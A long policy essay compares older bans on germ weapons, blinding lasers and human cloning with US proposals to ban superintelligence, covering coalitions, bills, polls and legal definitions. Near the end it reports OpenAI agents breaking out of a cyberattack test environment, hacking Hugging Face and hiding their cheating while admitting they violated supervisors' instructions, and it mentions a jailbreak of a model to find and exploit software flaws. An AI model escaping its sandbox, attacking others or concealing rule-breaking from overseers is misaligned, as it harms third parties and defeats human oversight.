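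On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 68 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The US government suspected a weapons accident, but some outside scientists, including Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had briefed the Senate in 1969, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. In 1992 he took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound. His team published these findings in 1994.

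The West learned the size of the programme only from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet biologist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, confirmed his account after moving to the United States in 1992. That April President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Russia agreed in September to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but it never opened its main military laboratories.

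### Why nobody inspects

Even with full access, an inspector would have trouble detecting violations. The Convention prohibits germs and toxins in types and amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine maker and a weapons maker can grow the same bacterium in the same tanks, so the inspector has to judge what the bacterium is for. A violator can also destroy a stock before a visit and grow another one afterwards.

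Governments began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By the spring of 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required each member to declare its most relevant laboratories and factories, accept a limited number of visits to them, and allow an investigation if another member accused it of cheating.

On 25 July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that no changes to the text would make it acceptable. He argued that it would not catch a determined cheat, who could leave a laboratory off the list, but that its visits could expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. This resembles the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections reveal either too little or too much. Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. Because the negotiators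 worked by consensus, the American refusal ended the talks.

The Senate had approved the Convention with no votes against, but agreeing that germ weapons should be illegal had required senators to give up almost nothing. Inspections would have burdened American laboratories and companies, and the broad agreement did not extend to accepting that burden.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a new working group in 2022. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text of its report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had five negotiating days left, scheduled for 7–11 December. Any member can block the report, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes objections from Iran and Russia in recent sessions. The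 United States questioned the wording on "legally-binding" verification. Countries were also still deeply divided over export controls, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), because some want easier access to biological technology and others want to keep the right to refuse sales. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

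Even a deal would not create inspections, as its verification clauses mainly list what later discussions might cover. It would set up one body to review new science and another to help countries cooperate. The United States has separately invited countries to join an AI project for monitoring compliance, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

The Convention has no inspectors, so the main public findings come from individual governments. The US State Department (2025) assessed that Russia and North Korea both had offensive programmes and were violating the Convention. In its view, Russia absorbed the Soviet programme rather than dismantling it. It was also concerned about military toxin research in China and about work in Iran that it found hard to distinguish from permitted medical research.

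The department published little of the evidence behind these findings. In 2005 it also named Cuba and Syria as possessing or pursuing biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association, but it did not assess either country in 2025. The American government was also badly wrong about Iraq's biological weapons in 2003. The accusation against Russia is more credible than most because Russia admitted inheriting a programme and has kept the main military sites closed, but outsiders cannot verify it.

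### Lasers that dazzle and lasers that blind

Nobody has proved a violation of the blinding laser protocol, partly because the ban depends on what a weapon is designed to do, which is hard to prove. A soldier's burned retina is not enough evidence. Someone has to find the device and show what its designers intended.

Dazzling lasers, or dazzlers, make this especially difficult. A dazzler shines a bright beam at a driver, pilot or gunner, who has to look away or temporarily can't see. The injury depends on how much light enters the eye and for how long, so a beam that merely dazzles someone a few hundred metres away may burn the retina at close range. Some of the dazzlers that Human Rights Watch complained about in 1998 were old blinding weapons that the Pentagon appeared to be converting, including a version of the cancelled rifle laser.

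Engineers can reduce the danger that laser dazzlers will blind people. *Laser blinding weapons*, an overview from a laser safety website, describes 1,653 dazzlers that the US Marine Corps arranged to buy in 2018. According to the manufacturer, these dazzlers detect people near the beam and lower their power to protect eyes. Article 2 of the protocol asks for this kind of precaution, though it doesn't require any particular device.

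A laser weapon classed as a "dazzler" can still do lasting harm. The Heritage Foundation describes the ZM-87, which China's Norinco put on sale in 1995, as technically a dazzler, but one that can permanently damage eyes at two to three kilometres, a range taken from Norinco's own fact sheet.

The largest reported number of injuries is from before the ban. In a 1997 document quoted by the laser safety site, the CIA counted more than 4,000 Iranian eye casualties from Iraqi lasers in the war of 1980–88. The CIA inferred from this number that Iraq had used some lasers specifically to injure people. If the CIA was right, Human Rights Watch was wrong to say that no country had used blinding lasers in war. But some of the injuries may have come from range-finders.

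The later incidents are smaller and mostly disputed:

- **Strait of Juan de Fuca, 1997.** Lieutenant Jack Daly, an American naval intelligence officer, and Captain Patrick Barnes, a Canadian pilot, suffered eye injuries while photographing a Russian merchant ship from a helicopter. In Daly, in *Statement of Lt. Jack Daly*, his 1999 testimony to Congress, he said that military experts had attributed the damage to a laser, possibly a range-finder. The Russian embassy had almost a day's notice before a search of the ship, which lasted at most two hours and covered only common areas. Nobody found the device. The protocol was not yet in force, and it might not have applied to a range-finder anyway.
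- **Korea, 2003.** North Korea may have aimed a ZM-87 at two American helicopters, according to the Heritage Foundation. North Korea has not joined the protocol.
- **Djibouti, 2018.** The Pentagon said that lasers from a Chinese base had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen. China denied it.

None of these incidents resembles the mass blinding that campaigners feared in 1995. The protocol may be part of the reason. But armies can also legally dazzle people and shoot them with ordinary weapons, so they lose little by giving up lasers built to blind.

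### Cloned babies that nobody has seen

On 27 December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by followers of the Raëlian religious sect, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. Its director, Brigitte Boisselier, promised a DNA test, which would have shown whether the child was a clone of the donor. The test never took place. The journalist who had agreed to organize it gave up within two weeks and said the claim might be a hoax.

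Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, also claimed in 2002 that women were carrying cloned babies, but never produced one. Panayiotis Zavos, an American fertility specialist, said in 2009 that he had placed 11 cloned embryos in four women without achieving a pregnancy. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. A couple could perhaps have hidden a cloned child, who would look like any other, but the people known to have tried cloning were eager for publicity.

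Laws against reproductive cloning are probably not the main reason that no cloned baby is known to have been born. Many countries have such laws, but people who wanted to clone humans talked openly about working wherever it was allowed. If the law were the main obstacle, we would expect a birth in a country without a ban.

Medical risk looks more important. In January 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. They transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy monkeys. Cells from adults, which an adult who wanted to be cloned would have to use, gave much worse results. Only two monkeys were born from 42 surrogates and 22 pregnancies, and both soon died. Some of the same scientists later improved the method, and in 2024 they described a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more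 than two years. Still, a doctor who tried to clone humans with these success rates would struggle to find patients or colleagues willing to take part.

Demand for human cloning is also low. Fertility clinics can already help most couples who want a child, so cloning would mainly attract people who can't produce eggs or sperm, or who want to replace someone who has died. By contrast, an American company clones dogs for around $50,000 each, because some owners want a copy badly enough to pay that and the law tolerates failed pregnancies in animals. This suggests that people don't refrain from cloning humans out of a general distaste for copying.

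The law still keeps reputable clinics and researchers away from human trials, without which nobody can make the procedure much safer for people. But its effect is hard to separate from that of professional ethics, which would keep most of the same scientists away even without a law.

### What makes a ban hold

| Technology | How visible is a violation? | What does the violator gain? | Who would punish it? |
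|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Poorly visible, because the work resembles medical research | Possibly a means of mass killing | The UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, or individual countries through sanctions |
| Blinding lasers | Injuries are visible, but the designer's purpose usually isn't | Little that dazzlers and ordinary weapons don't offer | No international body; the victim's government can protest |
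| Reproductive cloning | Easy to hide, but a DNA test can prove it | Fame, or a child for a few people with no alternative | Prosecutors where a statute exists; in the United States, mainly the FDA |
| Germline editing | Easy to hide without DNA from the child and both parents | Fame, avoidance of a disease and perhaps one day enhancement | National authorities, such as the Chinese court that jailed He Jiankui |

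Whether these bans were obeyed seems to depend more on how much a violator could gain than on how easily others could detect the violation. The Soviet Union built a network of biological weapons factories, but apparently nobody has given birth to a cloned baby, even though a cloned pregnancy would be easier to hide.

A government also can't be sent to prison for breaking a ban, as a doctor can. In January 1984 the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Convention, but it went on negotiating with Moscow about nuclear weapons. American diplomats did get results over a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated a different treaty and was impossible to hide. They told Moscow that there would be no new strategic arms agreements until it corrected the violation, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. Pressure over Sverdlovsk in the same period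 produced only a few more details.

More recent penalties have been milder. In May 2024 the United States sanctioned three Russian government bodies linked to chemical and biological weapons, along with four companies that supported them. A year later the State Department still considered Russia in violation.

Broad support for a ban can help enforce it, but only where supporters can find out what their government is doing and complain about it. When Army lawyers tried to narrow the laser ban in 1995, Senator Leahy and Representative Evans protested, and the defence secretary corrected the interpretation. Soviet scientists and legislators had no such freedom. The breadth of the American coalition for the Convention therefore gave senators very little evidence about whether the Soviet Union would obey it.

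### Whether a ban is worth having if some cheat

The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) presents both the favourable view of arms control and the critics' view that it restrains the United States too much and its adversaries too little. The usual reply to the critics is that laws against murder don't prevent every murder either. A ban can still reduce the number of countries that build a weapon and force the rest to work in secret. CBW Events gives the Biological Weapons Convention a major share of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread.

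That is plausible but hard to prove, since most countries showed little interest in these weapons to begin with. Other countries besides the Soviet Union cheated. South Africa ran a smaller programme in the 1980s while it was a member, and Iraq produced anthrax and botulinum toxin after signing the Convention but before ratifying it.

The Soviet case is a hard test for the reply because the treaty didn't restrain its most dangerous member. But Nixon had already given up the American weapons, so without the treaty the United States would most likely still have had no germ weapons, and the Soviet Union would have had at least as many as it did. The United States therefore gave up little by signing. The treaty also meant that the Soviet Union had to hide its programme, which made the weapons a poor deterrent because its enemies didn't know to fear them.

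Hiding the Soviet biological weapons program also did harm. Soviet officials lied about the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak while doctors were treating the victims, and the treaty gave them an extra reason to lie. Western governments underestimated the threat for years.

On balance the Convention was probably worth having, but largely because the United States could tolerate Soviet cheating. Its nuclear weapons gave the Soviet Union a strong reason not to start a germ war. Scher and colleagues can't defend a superintelligence treaty the same way, because they think one violation could kill everyone. If they are right, a superintelligence ban that one government secretly broke for fourteen years, as the Soviet Union broke the Convention before Pasechnik defected, would be a failure.

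## Who supports and who opposes a ban on superintelligence

The United States has no ban on superintelligence. Supporters of a ban have collected many signatures and introduced a bill, but there is no roll-call vote to analyse. By the standards we applied to the older coalitions, this one spans an unusually wide range of ideologies but so far has little support across party lines.

### What people have signed

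The best evidence that support for a ban crosses ideological lines is the October 2025 statement from Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which calls for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck among the first signatories. Other signatories include Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; the papal adviser Paolo Benanti; and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

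None of the four older restrictions had such a varied group of famous supporters. The campaign against blinding lasers united veterans with a Catholic peace movement, and opponents of human cloning included the Catholic bishops and a feminist health writer. But most voters would not have recognized the people involved.

The list is much weaker evidence of support in government. None of the signatories named in the announcement was a member of Congress. Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, had retired from the Navy, and Bannon and Rice had left the White House. In 1969 and 1995, the decisive figures were serving officials who could cancel a programme.

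Signing the statement also commits a person to very little. A senator who votes for a bill has to accept its definitions and penalties, and may face an opponent who quotes the vote in an advertisement. The signatories had to accept only one sentence, and they interpreted it differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Moore called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and "completely unnecessary". If developers could prove their systems safe, Russell's reason for signing would no longer apply, but Moore's still might.

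In March 2026 a group of conservative, progressive and civil society organizations published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles on AI. Endorsements from organizations may matter more than those from celebrities, because organizations can have members and lobbyists who keep working on an issue after the announcement. The National Right to Life Committee, for example, was still fighting over the details of cloning bills years after Dolly the sheep was cloned. But an organization can endorse general principles without agreeing to lobby for any particular law.

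A statement can also attract a broad list of signatories because they criticize the same target, even if they disagree about policy. For example, both people who want to ban superintelligence and people who oppose every restriction on AI could sign a statement accusing one AI company of hypocrisy.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The first bill to ban superintelligence came from the left. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

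The bill's known sponsors are Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Neither their announcement nor Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names a Republican supporter in Congress. The bill is H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate, according to *Congress*, a petition by the environmental group Food & Water Watch that seeks more sponsors.

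The sponsors presented the bill in terms that Republicans would find hard to adopt. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes it as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans can't control. Some conservatives do worry about the tech companies' size and power, including Bannon, who has joined Sanders in opposing data centres. But a Republican senator who agreed about the danger would still have to support a new cabinet department and a bill written by two of the most left-wing members of Congress. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

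Republicans held the Senate 53–47 in July 2026. With that split, the bill would need 13 of the 53 Republicans, or 25 percent, to reach 60 votes, even if every Democrat and independent supported it. The average Senate Republican voted against the party 4 percent of the time in 2025. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes, including 20 Republicans, or 38 percent. Defections on this scale aren't impossible, since 31 percent of House Democrats voted for the broad cloning ban in 2001. But that bill had a Democratic sponsor, and many of those Democrats represented voters who opposed abortion.

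Democratic support is not guaranteed either. In August, Casar led 18 members of Congress in asking Speaker Mike Johnson to hold hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). That is far fewer than the 48 or 51 members who asked the Pentagon to renounce deliberate blinding in 1995, even though hearings are a much smaller request. But the request came before a month of alarming news about AI, so the number may understate the support Casar has now.

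Outside Congress, the bill has some support from people who build AI. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because he thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Some CRISPR pioneers similarly asked for a moratorium on edited babies in 2019. Few people who worked on the Army's laser programme or research cloning publicly asked Congress to stop that work.

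Some natural allies have not endorsed the ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that "a more measured approach is necessary". Signatories of the 2025 statement might also hesitate. They asked for a prohibition on AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, with conditions for ending it. The definition in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covers systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and their ban has no end date.

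Any bill that has not become law expires when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

### Bills that Republicans have sponsored

Several Republicans have put their names on restrictions that fall well short of a ban.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI |
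| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (March 2026) | Sanders (independent), Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Halt new AI data centres until protections are in place |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Make developers submit advanced systems for federal testing before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Make developers able to shut down their most powerful systems, and let the government order it in an emergency |
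| Stop Rogue AI Act (September 2026) | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Have a federal agency publish voluntary standards for AI agents |

Neither of the two bills here that would stop AI companies from building something has a Republican sponsor, while each of the three that would let them continue under some supervision has one. The sample is small, and one sponsor from each party is far less than a cross-party coalition, but the pattern suggests that the parties can agree more easily on making AI safer than on giving it up. Similarly, the Senate in 1969 unanimously approved safety rules for chemical and biological weapons without voting on whether to give them up.

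The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is the strictest of the three. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the Department of Energy to run the tests. The department would look for signs that a system could become a weapon or escape human control, then help develop possible rules for superintelligence (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). A company that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025), the senators' joint announcement, cites national security, civil liberties and protections for workers as reasons for the programme, and a senator could support it for any one of these alone.

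Hawley's interest in AI goes well beyond the risk of losing control of it. Reason (2025) reported that he introduced another bill, the AI LEAD Act, the same week, while courts were considering whether chatbot companies owed a duty of care to teenagers who had killed themselves. Concern about children also led Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, to tell state agencies in March 2026 to work with Tegmark's institute on protecting families from AI companion apps. These alliances give opponents of superintelligence a way to meet Republican officials, but an official who wants safer chatbots may not want to ban a technology that doesn't yet exist.

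The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no further action as of June 2026.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when they broke out of the test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. About a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security fine a company up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. Moran was not trying to stop the technology. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," he said.

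Under the kill switch bill from Reps. Lieu and Moran, Homeland Security would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). This gives a say to officials who care about trade and intelligence as well as safety, which probably makes the bill easier for a Republican to support.

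Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, noted that the act's guidelines would be voluntary. Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte were also drafting an AI bill, according to Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push*.

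Some people who want a complete halt are willing to support weaker bills. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an article on a site run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the testing bill "an exciting step" because it would create an institution that could later support stronger rules. In the cloning debate, by contrast, most opponents of research cloning rejected a narrow law because they thought it would endorse something wicked. People who fear superintelligence have less reason to object to a testing programme on those grounds, though some may worry that it would make a dangerous technology look respectable.

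### What the Senate's 99–1 vote was about

In the most lopsided vote in Congress on AI restrictions, the Senate removed a moratorium on AI regulation from a large tax and spending bill by 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025. The moratorium would have discouraged states from enforcing their own AI rules, so removing it left them free to regulate.

A vote against the clause restricting state AI laws is weak evidence that a senator supports a ban on superintelligence. The senator could have opposed the clause to protect a state law on faked videos, or because they believe states should make their own decisions. Voting to let California regulate chatbots doesn't commit a senator to any federal restriction.

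The margin is also a misleading measure of opinion about the clause. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed it in the Senate, voted with the 99 once it was clear he had lost. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. This means 1 of 53 Republicans, or 2 percent, and no Democrats voted against the majority of their party. As with the 90–0 vote for the Biological Weapons Convention, the total doesn't show how strongly senators felt.

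Supporters of the clause were trying again within five months. The Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) released a letter in late November objecting to attempts to revive it through the annual defence bill or by executive action. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) surveyed its members, and a supermajority opposed putting it in the defence bill. In 2026, overriding state AI laws was still a top priority for Cruz and Trump, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, where the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has been pending. He told Raw Story that AI had "very real downside risks" as well as enormous benefits for productivity, and that he was looking for measures with enough support to pass.

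### What the public wants depends on the question

In a national poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Robust regulation of AI had the support of 73 percent, and only 5 percent supported the existing unregulated development.

Tegmark then said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted from 100 the 5 percent who liked the status quo. The remaining 95 percent would include people who wanted light rules and people who had no opinion, so the figure reflects how few people liked the status quo rather than how many wanted to prohibit anything. A campaigner could therefore use the same poll to quote 64 percent for prohibition, 73 percent for regulation or 95 percent for dissatisfaction.

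The 64 percent measures support for waiting until superintelligence is safe, not support for the Sanders–Casar bill. Waiting appeals both to people who would never allow superintelligence and to people who expect to allow it fairly soon. A permanent ban would presumably get less support. Support might also be lower if the question mentioned the chance of China building superintelligence first, or of losing new medical treatments. The institute also had an interest in the result, since it was campaigning for the policy.

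The institute's announcement did not break down the results by party, which would be the most useful figure to have. Republican legislators would have some room to break with the president if Republican and Democratic voters were equally worried, but sponsoring a ban would put them at considerable risk in a primary if most of the support came from Democrats. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that AI regulation had scrambled political alliances among voters as well as in Washington, but that could mean that each party is divided, not that a majority of each wants a ban.

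High numbers wouldn't settle the matter anyway, as the failure of the cloning bills showed.

### The White House

Trump is the most important opponent because he could veto a ban and because Republican legislators are reluctant to defy him. He told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also described AI as a race that the United States was winning, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". On this view, a country that bans superintelligence forfeits the race.

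Nixon thought the US could give up germ weapons because its nuclear arsenal made them unnecessary. A president who believes superintelligence will decide which country is dominant has no comparable substitute for it.

Even so, Trump's administration has restricted advanced AI when it saw a specific danger. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 so that the model would find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. The order barred only foreign nationals from using them, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

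That measure was brief, limited, and aimed at hacking rather than superintelligence. But it shows that an administration hostile to general regulation can take a leading model off the market without a vote in Congress. As with William Perry's laser policy, though, officials can easily reverse such a decision.

### The AI companies

The AI companies' position is harder to summarize than that of the biotechnology firms that fought the broad cloning ban. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for more government oversight, which put them at odds with Trump. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act at the time Sanders released his bill. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said his company needed more time to catch up on safety.

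But wanting oversight is very different from wanting a ban. On the day Sanders announced his bill, OpenAI released a new model, Astra, that its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to be artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly equals human reasoning. Sanders and Casar complain that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but had not taken meaningful steps to back up those promises. Companies can sincerely ask for rules and still dislike any rule that would end their main project. Like the armies that discussed blinding lasers, they may also accept a restriction only if it binds their competitors too.

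Parts of the AI industry are spending money to influence who gets elected to regulate it. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It supports candidates in both parties who favour light regulation of AI. This spending can affect many more races than the ones it targets, because a legislator who has seen a colleague attacked may decide to avoid the subject. Casar has urged Democrats to refuse the industry's support and has criticized Leading the Future by name, according to Common Dreams.

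Supporters of restrictions have money too. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute started a multimillion-dollar national advertising and lobbying effort for AI safety rules. Neither side spent comparable sums on any of the older bans.

The industry's suppliers have similar interests. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting new data centres in March, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said the halt would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and drain billions from local tax revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The value view predicts this kind of opposition. Almost every state has data centres or wants them, so the losses from a halt would be visible in many districts. A ban on superintelligence alone might leave most of those buildings in use,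 but their owners could reasonably fear that demand for new ones would fall.

### Democrats who want something else

Many Democrats want to regulate AI without banning superintelligence. In the week of the bill's release, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a regulatory plan. A few days earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom of California had ordered officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Both are possible presidential candidates. House Democrats also had a commission, co-chaired by Lieu, preparing proposals in case they won the chamber in the November midterms.

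Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that progressives saw the ban as a top priority for Congress and for the party's presidential candidates. If they succeed in making it one, more Democrats will support the ban, but Republicans could come to oppose it on principle as a Democratic position. The cross-ideological alliance is most useful against this risk. Sanders and Bannon both attended a conference on AI legislation in Washington in mid-September, and Republicans can cite Bannon's support in a way they could never cite Sanders's.

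### Think tanks and the fear of China

ITIF opposed the bill as soon as Sanders and Casar announced it. It accepts that advanced AI raises real questions for policymakers but thinks a ban would sacrifice too many benefits. Casar has responded to this kind of objection by saying that his bill would not pause all AI and by talking about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". Their underlying disagreement is about whether the country can get most of AI's benefits without superintelligence.

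The objection with the most appeal in both parties is that restrictions could help China. In March, critics from both parties said the data centre moratorium could give China an advantage, according to Fine Day Radio. Casar says people in the technology industry and elsewhere have raised a similar objection to his bill, because it would impose a pause at home before any international agreement. His bill would have the State Department pursue agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, which he compared to Cold War agreements in a television interview posted as Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*.

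Unlike the other objections, this one depends on what China does. Someone who opposes a ban only because China would continue should, in principle, support an international ban if China's compliance could be verified, while someone who thinks a ban would hurt the economy will oppose an international one as well. Steinhauser has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Neither asked for a ban, but an inspection agreement would remove part of the case against one.

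It wouldn't persuade Trump if he means what he told the United Nations, because he objected to international control itself. It is also hard to tell how many people sincerely hold the conditional view and how many use it because it sounds better than defending profits.

### The nearest past coalition

The alliance against all human cloning is the older coalition most similar to the one against superintelligence. It also joined religious conservatives with left-wing critics of corporate power, and the two groups wanted the same ban for different reasons. In both coalitions, the left-wing signatories have been more visible in the press than in roll-call votes. Opponents of the cloning ban included a growing industry and people who hoped the technology would cure diseases.

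The coalition for banning superintelligence differs most from the one against cloning in its support in Congress. The National Right to Life Committee and its allies had spent decades building support among Republicans, and 200 House Republicans voted for the broad cloning ban in 2001. President Bush also supported it. The superintelligence coalition has evangelical signatories but no comparable influence in either party, and the president opposes a ban.

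The present coalition has an advantage over the one against cloning because legislators have no settled positions on superintelligence. Most of them knew how they would vote on embryos because they had taken sides on abortion long before the cloning debate. On AI, Hawley, Moran and Lawler have each worked with a Democrat, and the companies' own leaders disagree with the president. A serious accident could therefore change more votes than the news about cloning did in 2001 and 2002, when the House margin hardly moved.

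The campaign against blinding lasers is a more encouraging precedent for supporters. Its main champions in Congress were three Democrats at a time when Republicans controlled both chambers, and the executive branch opposed a ban until a few months before accepting one. But Defense Secretary William Perry was deciding about a weapon that his own department was buying. Private companies own the leading AI systems, so a lasting ban would almost certainly need votes in Congress that the coalition doesn't have.

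## What a ban on superintelligence would have to define, detect and give up

Even with enough votes for a ban, Congress would have to decide exactly what to prohibit. Sceptics of comparing AI with older technologies think the differences would ruin any such law. They argue that superintelligence is harder to define than a blinding laser, that a secret project might be hard to find, and that giving up superintelligence would mean losing far greater benefits than giving up germ weapons did.

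### What the Sanders–Casar bill would ban

The sponsors have published two versions of their definition. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September 2026 covered AI systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also covered any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

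The bill they introduced on 23 September seems narrower, because a system that merely equals people would no longer count. It covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also describes a system that "exceeds" human ability.

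That change matters for products already on sale. The strongest models of late 2026 write software, prove new theorems and find security flaws at least as well as most professionals. Under the first wording, a prosecutor could make a good case that they are already superintelligent, because a "broad range" of tasks needn't include everything. The case is weaker under the second wording, where it would depend on whether "human" means a typical adult or the best specialist, and on how a court counts tasks. The first wording would probably ban Astra, which OpenAI's president said might be artificial general intelligence, but the second might not.

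But the bill also has a second, much broader prohibition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, points out that the bill outlaws any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company. The first of the six listed traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. According to Roll Call, others include the capacity to deceive people, modify the system's own functions, and help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

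Today's leading models appear to have several of these traits. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can hack into computers, another trait on the list, and "can automate research to build smarter AI". More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. Axios reported that the agents tried to hide their cheating while admitting to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

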